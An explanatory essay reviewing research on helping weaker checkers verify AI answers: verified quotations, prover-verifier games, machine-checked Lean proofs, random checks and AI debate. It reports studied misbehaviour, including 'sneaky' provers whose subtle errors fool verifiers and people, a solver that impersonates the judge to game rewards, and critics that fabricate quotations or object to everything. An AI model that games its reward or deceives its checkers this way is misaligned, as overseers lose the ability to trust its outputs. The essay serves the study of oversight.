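*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, describes GopherCite, an early attempt to train a model to support its answers. GopherCite searched the web and gave each answer with a quotation that it had to copy word for word from a page it found. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and DeepMind used their judgments for preference training. Raters saw the quotation beside the answer, so they could check the answer with little effort.

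People judged GopherCite's responses plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest. But its developers warned that a claim can be false even when evidence supports it. Their method guaranteed exact quotations and rewarded responses that the quotations supported, but did little to ensure that a passage was representative or its source reliable.

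More recent work trains models on where people want citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence needed a citation more. People most often chose medical claims. The researchers gave 11 language models the same choices, and the best model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model chose sentences with numbers less often than people did.

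Ando and Harada then used DPO to train five open models on about half of the choices. The 11.8% improvement they report is the best of the five results, and it comes from a small Llama model whose agreement rose from 50.0% to only about 56%. Two other models improved by 9% to 10%, and the remaining two became slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, or how much agreement a model could reach.

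This kind of training could help readers by putting citations on the claims they most want to check. But the participants saw no sources, so the training can't teach a model whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. A medical claim with an irrelevant link satisfies the participants' preference as well as one with a link to a good clinical trial.

Counting citations is no better as a target. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often (84.7%) but was right more often (93.7%). Across the six chatbots tested, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six is too few to rule out a real relationship.

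The alternative is to reward support that someone or something has verified. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) trains language models to cite with the help of other models that estimate whether a passage supports a statement. A little arithmetic shows why this leads to different behaviour from rewarding what people like. Suppose a rater gives an answer g extra points for having a citation, but takes away L points after opening the source and finding that it doesn't support the claim. If the rater opens the source with probability s, an unsupported citation changes the expected reward by

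(1 − s)g − sL.

This is positive when s is less than g/(g + L). If a citation gains 0.3 points and getting caught loses 1, adding an unsupported citation raises the expected score as long as raters open fewer than 23% of sources. Raters who checked as rarely as the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment would reward it. Raters who opened 26% of sources would barely discourage it, and only if they recognised every bad citation they checked.

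If software opens every source, an unsupported citation loses points whenever the software recognises that it is unsupported. The model can then earn a higher reward by finding a better source, narrowing the claim or changing the answer to match the evidence. If the reward is approval from raters who seldom open the sources, the model can raise it just by adding a link.

A model can also earn a reward for verified support by choosing a passage that supports a wrong answer and ignoring everything that contradicts it. The 2024 paper on factual consistency models warns that even a correctly cited passage can mislead without its context, and that a model might cherry-pick evidence as people do. If training removes irrelevant links and invented quotations, a larger share of the remaining errors could therefore be real quotations that give a false impression, which readers find hardest to detect.

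Developers could reduce this risk by checking each answer against every page the model retrieved, including those it didn't cite. They could also reward a second model for finding evidence that the first one left out, as some debate methods do. In the drug trial example, the second model would only have to quote the next sentence.

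## Tests of reasoning steps that a weaker checker can verify

Unlike a citation, a worked solution can let readers check an answer without an outside source, by confirming that each step follows from the last. This helps only if checking takes less skill or time than solving, and if a wrong solution contains a mistake that the checker will find. Training for approval guarantees neither condition. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models directly to write solutions that can be checked.

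### The prover-verifier game

The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which scores them. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two requirements. Completeness means a helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is as capable as the helpful one and is trying to fool it. Real models can't meet either requirement perfectly, so the team aimed for a verifier that often accepts correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones under a limited amount of attack.

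The team used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. In each round, the team first trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. It then trained the prover with PPO, telling it in the prompt to be either helpful or "sneaky", which meant writing a solution with a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

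The reward depended on the role, whether the answer was right, and how the verifier's score compared with the average for other solutions to the same problem.

| Role | Right, above-average score | Wrong, above-average score | Below-average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Gains the score | Loses the score | Loses 1 |
| Sneaky | Loses the score | Gains the score | Loses 1 |

Unlike ordinary preference training, this method penalizes the helpful prover more for errors that are more convincing. The sneaky prover searches for errors that the verifier misses, and the team adds them to the verifier's training data for the next round. The team then resets both models to their original state, so only the verifier's data changes between rounds.

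Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The team also trained separate attackers, but after the first round, none fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for longer.

The gap in ability between the two models also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor settings as the cause. But if the failure with the small verifier reflects a real limit, the method may stop working when a model is too far ahead of whoever checks it.

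A verifier can also learn to recognise the helpful prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. Under a different reward, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote in such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart. A verifier that relies on this difference can score well, but a dishonest prover could later copy the helpful prover's style.

### What people caught and what they missed

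The team also trained a prover without the game, with getting the right answer as its only goal. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, even though the answers were right. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

In the main test of the game, 75 contractors judged solutions under the same time limit. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. From round to round, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were only about as easy to judge as the original model's, but more of them were right.

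In a smaller pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it would have made them more accurate. They still caught a fairly high proportion of the errors.

In a late round, the sneaky prover answered a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and gave each flatmate's share as $100. The quotient is actually 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step is sound and the arithmetic looks neat, so a reader who doesn't repeat the division could easily miss the mistake.

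If the pilot result is right, a format designed for checking doesn't by itself protect people from being persuaded by flawed solutions. The sneaky solutions were laid out in the same steps as the helpful ones, and practice against a better verifier made their flaws harder for people to see. The verifier improved because it trained on those flaws, but the people received no such training. The solutions became more complete but less sound for human readers, as Kirchner and colleagues define those terms.

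The protection came from using the correct answers in the reward. The same network wrote both kinds of solution, and only the prompt and its reward differed. The team also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, while retraining the verifier each round. This is close to ordinary preference training with a regularly updated reward model. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but human accuracy, again measured in the flawed pilot, did not change significantly.

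The two human results are consistent if small verifiers and hurried people miss similar things. That similarity would make a small model a useful substitute for a human checker in training, but tricks developed against the model would also work on people, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A developer could respond by showing readers the trained verifier's score alongside the solution, or by using sneaky solutions to teach people what to look for. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that criticise other models' work.

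### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much better people can check the legible answers. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, but readers can't check its answers and accept them all. Of 100 answers, they accept 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Suppose a more legible model is right 60% of the time, and readers judge its answers correctly nine times in ten. Of 100 answers, they accept 54 right ones and 4 wrong ones. That is 26 fewer right answers, but only 7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20%. Many people would prefer the first model for homework and the second for calculating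 drug doses.

The true loss of accuracy from making solutions readable may be smaller. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and justify it, which may have limited its accuracy. They could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, while its solutions were less accurate but still readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They proposed using one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a proof that people can follow. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning trace.

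### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee developed that proposal into a "decoupled" game. They first train a solver for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions in a checkable form and must keep the final answer. Kim and Lee call this being faithful, which is narrower than the usual meaning because the translation doesn't have to report how the solver reached its answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

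Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. In the original game, a prover had to be right every time to count as checkable. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the proof whenever the answer is right, so a system can make mistakes and still be perfectly checkable if the verifier rejects all of them.

Kim and Lee analyze a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the translators respond as well as they can. They prove that the game is at equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts the translator's proofs of right answers, and the verifier accepts no argument for a wrong answer.

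The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices. But a verifier that can already recognise every right answer doesn't need an explanation. The theorem therefore shows that the incentives favour a good outcome, but not that a weak checker can reach the equilibrium.

The experiments again used grade-school mathematics, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

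The translated solutions kept the solver's accuracy because the translator copied the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The evidence that they were easier to check is that they generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. No humans took part in the experiments, so we don't know whether people could judge the translations more accurately.

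The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to write a proof of each wrong answer. This is much the same task as the sneaky translator's. Kim and Lee tried to discourage convincing proofs of wrong answers by subtracting the verifier's score when it was above average. But the penalty for a below-average score was a flat 2 points, and with four translations per solution, the penalty for an above-average score was at most about 1.7. Under these settings, a translation of a wrong answer still received a higher reward if it was more convincing than average. A safer design might let the translator report that it can't find a valid proof.

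### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof assistant rejects a wrong step however well it is presented. One example is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each proof follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean has had bugs, including one that affected the soundness of its proof checking, but tone and fluency don't affect its checks.

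In August 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to a technical report from Anthropic, humans wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

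Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the result. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that his own computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claim about the proof until he had seen the code compile, which required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

To trust the conclusion, a reader has to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the one-line statement, along with the definitions it uses, means what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. They don't have to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems, because a useless or badly stated one still couldn't make Lean accept a false final theorem. The proof is an extreme case of a weaker checker verifying stronger work. It is also a poor explanation in the everyday sense, because its 13 million lines of code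 can make a person certain of the theorem without helping them understand it much.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it.

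That mistake is fairly safe because it blocks the proof. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the statement accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true and has a trivial proof. If a model writes the statements itself and developers reward it for any proof that Lean accepts, it will get more reward when it makes mistakes like this.

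For some theorems, a successful proof is good evidence that the formal statement is correct. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

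Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement by hand, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team had chosen these theorems partly because they were easy to state, so error rates could be higher in harder subjects. The experts confirmed and fixed the problems the models had found, which shows that AI can help check formal statements.

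Translating a Lean statement back into ordinary language can help people check it. On *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform on which Anthropic based its system for the Fermat proof, a separate AI agent reads the Lean version without seeing the original theorem and writes out what it means. A person then compares that with the original and has to confirm each core statement individually. This lets mathematicians who don't know Lean take part, but they depend on the agent to report accurately what the code says, and a paraphrase that corrected a faulty statement without saying so would mislead them.

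### Steps that only look checkable

Most readers of a machine-checked result will read an ordinary paper with a note that Lean has verified it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three things that such a note can blur. Lean checks only one of them, the statement proved in Lean. The other two are the theorem in the paper and the achievement claimed in the announcement.

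The theorem that Lean checks can differ from the one a paper claims to prove. Buzzard looked at a collection of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so this isn't deception, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was available could easily assume that it did.

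A written argument may be wrong even when Lean verifies a proof of the right theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a proof with the right factors, which Lean verified.

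Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and proves it by a different calculation. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the result can be sound even though nobody has machine-checked the explanation that people read.

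Without a proof assistant, numbered steps and equations may only make an argument look checkable. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers, but readers couldn't necessarily verify the steps. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI at first thought one attempt was likely correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts.

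A more useful test is whether a check would probably have failed if the answer were wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says in reply. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as never booking a speaker into two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of them, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the problem. If the AI chooses the requirement, the chance may be zero. Asking the AI for clarification may help the organiser decide what to check next, but the AI's reply doesn't count as evidence.

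Random checks are weak when a single error is enough to make an answer wrong. Twenty of them would catch a schedule with ten broken requirements 88% of the time, but one with a single broken requirement only 18% of the time. Some tasks allow much better checks. Freivalds' method tests whether the product of two large matrices A and B is C by picking a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If any entry in C is wrong, the comparison fails at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes ten independent checks less than once in a thousand attempts.

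More checking can be less reliable, because people make mistakes when they check. If an organiser misjudges 2% of the requirements they check and rejects the schedule after any failure, a perfect schedule will pass 20 checks only 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which several small checks are more reliable than one large one. Their guarantees depend on knowing how often people err, and their simulations used language models in place of people. They also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

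Using a language model as the checker instead of a person doesn't avoid this problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model working near the limit of its ability may reject valid steps or miss flawed ones. The writer of an argument can also spread a weakness across so many steps that nobody can identify the one that fails. Researchers who study debate call this an obfuscated argument.

### Which tasks break down into checkable steps

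Tasks suit this approach if their answers are definitely right or wrong and small, conclusive tests can expose errors. Arithmetic, matrix multiplication, timetables and formal proofs qualify. Software qualifies in part because anyone can run a program, but a wrong program can pass the few tests that someone tries, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but someone must first write down exactly what the program should do, which is the problem of the formal statement again.

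Some questions have definite answers but no checkable reasons for them. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. Their method also needs known answers for training, so they expect it to be less useful where those are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

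A weaker checker can verify only some of the steps in a forecast. Suppose an AI predicts a 70% chance that a new railway line will open late. A reader can check how many earlier lines opened late and whether the AI worked out the percentage correctly, but can't calculate whether those lines are a fair comparison or how much weight a recent change of contractor deserves. The outcome will eventually provide some evidence, and people can use a proper scoring rule to judge a long series of forecasts, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide today.

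Value judgments are even harder to check. Whether a city should spend its money on the railway or on housing depends partly on costs and passenger numbers, which people can check, and partly on how much the city's residents ought to care about each. Zhang and colleagues leave statements without a definite truth value out of their model. An AI can still divide an argument for the railway into numbered steps, and the steps about costs may all be correct, but checking them doesn't show that the recommendation is right.

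## Tests of two-sided explanations, critiques and debate

A reader who can't check an AI's argument for the railway could ask a second AI to argue for housing. Each AI then gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the reader compares two arguments instead of judging one. Irving and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) say debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying.

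Opposition can also cancel out rhetoric. Suppose the facts favour the right one of two answers by one unit of log-odds, so a judge who hears no arguments picks it 73% of the time. A well-written argument adds k units to whichever answer it supports. If a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right with probability

½[σ(1 + k) + σ(1 − k)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

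At k = 2, this is 61%, and it approaches 50% as k grows. In a debate, both sides add k, so the judge is right with probability σ(1 + k − k) = 73%, however large k is. Debate therefore protects the judge from rhetoric if both sides are equally good at it, and improves on 73% only if arguing helps the right side more. If the wrong side is better at rhetoric, or can invent evidence that its opponent can't disprove, the judge may do worse than with no arguments.

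The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested gave only fragile evidence of a benefit, and nobody had selected them for persuasiveness.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues tested debate under that kind of selection, using science-fiction stories from QuALITY, again with two possible answers per question. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations matched it word for word. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer and took the judge's questions. The adviser's answer was wrong half the time. The adviser could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges had about the same amount to read in both setups.

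| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | GPT-4-Turbo as judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

To make debaters and advisers more persuasive, the team had another model choose the most convincing of up to 32 versions of each argument (best-of-N selection). Like the judge, this model couldn't see the story. Some debaters and advisers also revised their arguments in response to critiques. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved more when they were defending the right answer. This is the most direct evidence that the format can determine whether the same pressure to persuade misleads or informs readers.

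Selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that preference training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so the wrong arguments had more room to improve. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can answer those arguments.

However, the trend comes from model judges. The 21 human judges saw only highly persuasive debaters, so their results show that debate worked better than a single adviser at that level, but don't show whether more persuasive debaters make people more accurate. The team also chose these judges from 30 trainees for their agreement with one another and the quality of their written reasons.

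The model judge may have been unusually easy for a single adviser to fool. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the judge in what appears to be this experiment believed the adviser about 90% of the time. With an accuracy of 54%, this implies the judge accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better calibrated judge and used a form of DPO to train debaters to win. According to the talk, stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, and no other format showed a significant improvement.

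The quotation tool was probably essential. When Khan and colleagues removed it, model judges became less accurate because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. The team points out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Judges were much more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, so free-form argument helped the wrong side even with an opponent present.

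### Less favourable conditions

In earlier experiments with QuALITY, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write short arguments for both answers, first in one turn and then in two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the result as a failure to improve judges' accuracy. The arguments were shorter than those in Khan and colleagues' debates and, unlike them, weren't selected from many attempts, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But showing judges an argument for each answer evidently isn't enough to improve their accuracy.

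Another reason for caution is that much of debate's benefit on QuALITY may have come from giving judges evidence, and less from helping them weigh it. A judge who can't see the story will learn something from almost any honest quotation, whereas a user who asks a chatbot to solve a maths problem can already see the whole problem. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser on those tasks. Carro and colleagues report that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without help.

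### People as judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested debate on people who hold mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged controversial factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The benefit was greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, so debate may do less for the most misinformed.

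Carro and colleagues asked people to judge claims about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. After a debate, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a conversation with a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks. The group started below 50%, so people who lost faith in a wrong belief and then guessed would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which gives the final score of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than chance. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores is also within its margin of error.

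Two other groups also read debates and were scored before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither increase was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reported percentages imply a rise from 48% to 59% across all three groups (about 320 people). This suggests that debate helps people modestly on questions they know little about, but far less than on QuALITY, where judges could rely on verified quotations.

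Discussion added almost nothing to these gains. When the team instead combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028).

Model judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that wasn't quite significant. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who uses a model to judge debates during training can't assume the model will respond as people do.

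*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rhetorical tricks used by only one side. The team gave 369 people debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the team rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or lean on an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

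Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Again, arguments selected for persuading models also persuaded people. The log-odds example predicts this effect when one side uses more rhetoric than the other. The result doesn't show how people would respond if both sides used the same tricks, which is more likely when the debaters are two copies of one model with the same training.

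Participants who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%). However, the question about the trick came after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in an argument they have already rejected.

The team also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the gap could arise because the first two were easier.

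### Written critiques and invented faults

A critique is a less demanding form of opposition, in which one model points out errors in another's answer without defending an alternative. Elasky et al. cite Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024), where such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

The faults a critic invents matter more as answers improve. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100, and a critic finds fault with 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A reader who believes every objection will reject four wrong answers and 19 right ones, so critiques of a reliable system are useful mainly to readers who can check them.

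Elasky and colleagues found the same condition when models were the judges. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model answered programming problems and grid puzzles, and the weaker one judged the answers. The judge could see each problem in full, and a critic from the stronger model could agree or disagree with the answer. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with a single adviser, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before, which is the pattern an informative explanation should produce.

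In the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less for itself once the critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's objection instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the team acknowledges, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, before relying on a critic, developers can test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge keeps checking for itself.

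One critique provided almost all the benefit. Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, made no measurable difference. A chatbot's answer shown with one independent critique could therefore be nearly as useful as a full debate and much quicker to read, though this experiment had no human readers.

### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic to win, unlike the critics above. They used reinforcement learning to train one model both as a solver, which answered competition-style maths problems, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model judged whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes that went to the solver, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The correct answers were not used to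 calculate the rewards.

Without a critic, the solver's reward from the judge rose, but its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Early in training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. In practice, avoiding the later decline may matter more, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

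The same team tried two formats that resemble common remedies. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, as in ordinary preference training, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to write numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver also failed to help.

But the critic also learned to persuade. In early tests, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because objecting to everything earned more reward.

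With a weakened judge, the critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution and added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the replies used similar tactics.

Debate training in this experiment therefore improved the solver's answers more than the critiques. A developer could use the critic during training and then show users only the solver's work, but showing them the critic's text as a neutral second opinion would be risky. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in a similar experiment, in which accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse. Both teams trained on mathematics, so the results don't show what would happen on questions without definite answers.

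### Errors that neither side can find

Even an honest and skilful critic may lose to an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with an example from Barnes (2020). Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors of x into groups and claims that no group contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test showing that x isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so the opponent can't tell which claim is false.

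If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, it will probably pick a true one and lose. The dishonest debater has turned an easy question into one that neither side can answer. A judge who knew about the quick test could ask for its result here, but other questions may have no such test. Barnes found that such arguments also emerged in practice, without anyone setting out to construct them.

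In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It defends that claim by dividing it again, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The further off the estimator's probability was in the direction the prover named, the larger the prover's reward.

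Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still say that one must be false, so the whole argument fails. If the prover picks a part, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate will be off by only 10 points. If the prover hides another error the same way at the next level, the estimate will be off by about one point. So the prover gains little from hiding an error that it can't locate either.

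Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover.

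For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion depends only on what most studies find, then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol limits false acceptance by rejecting claims that have only unstable arguments in their favour, even when those claims are true.

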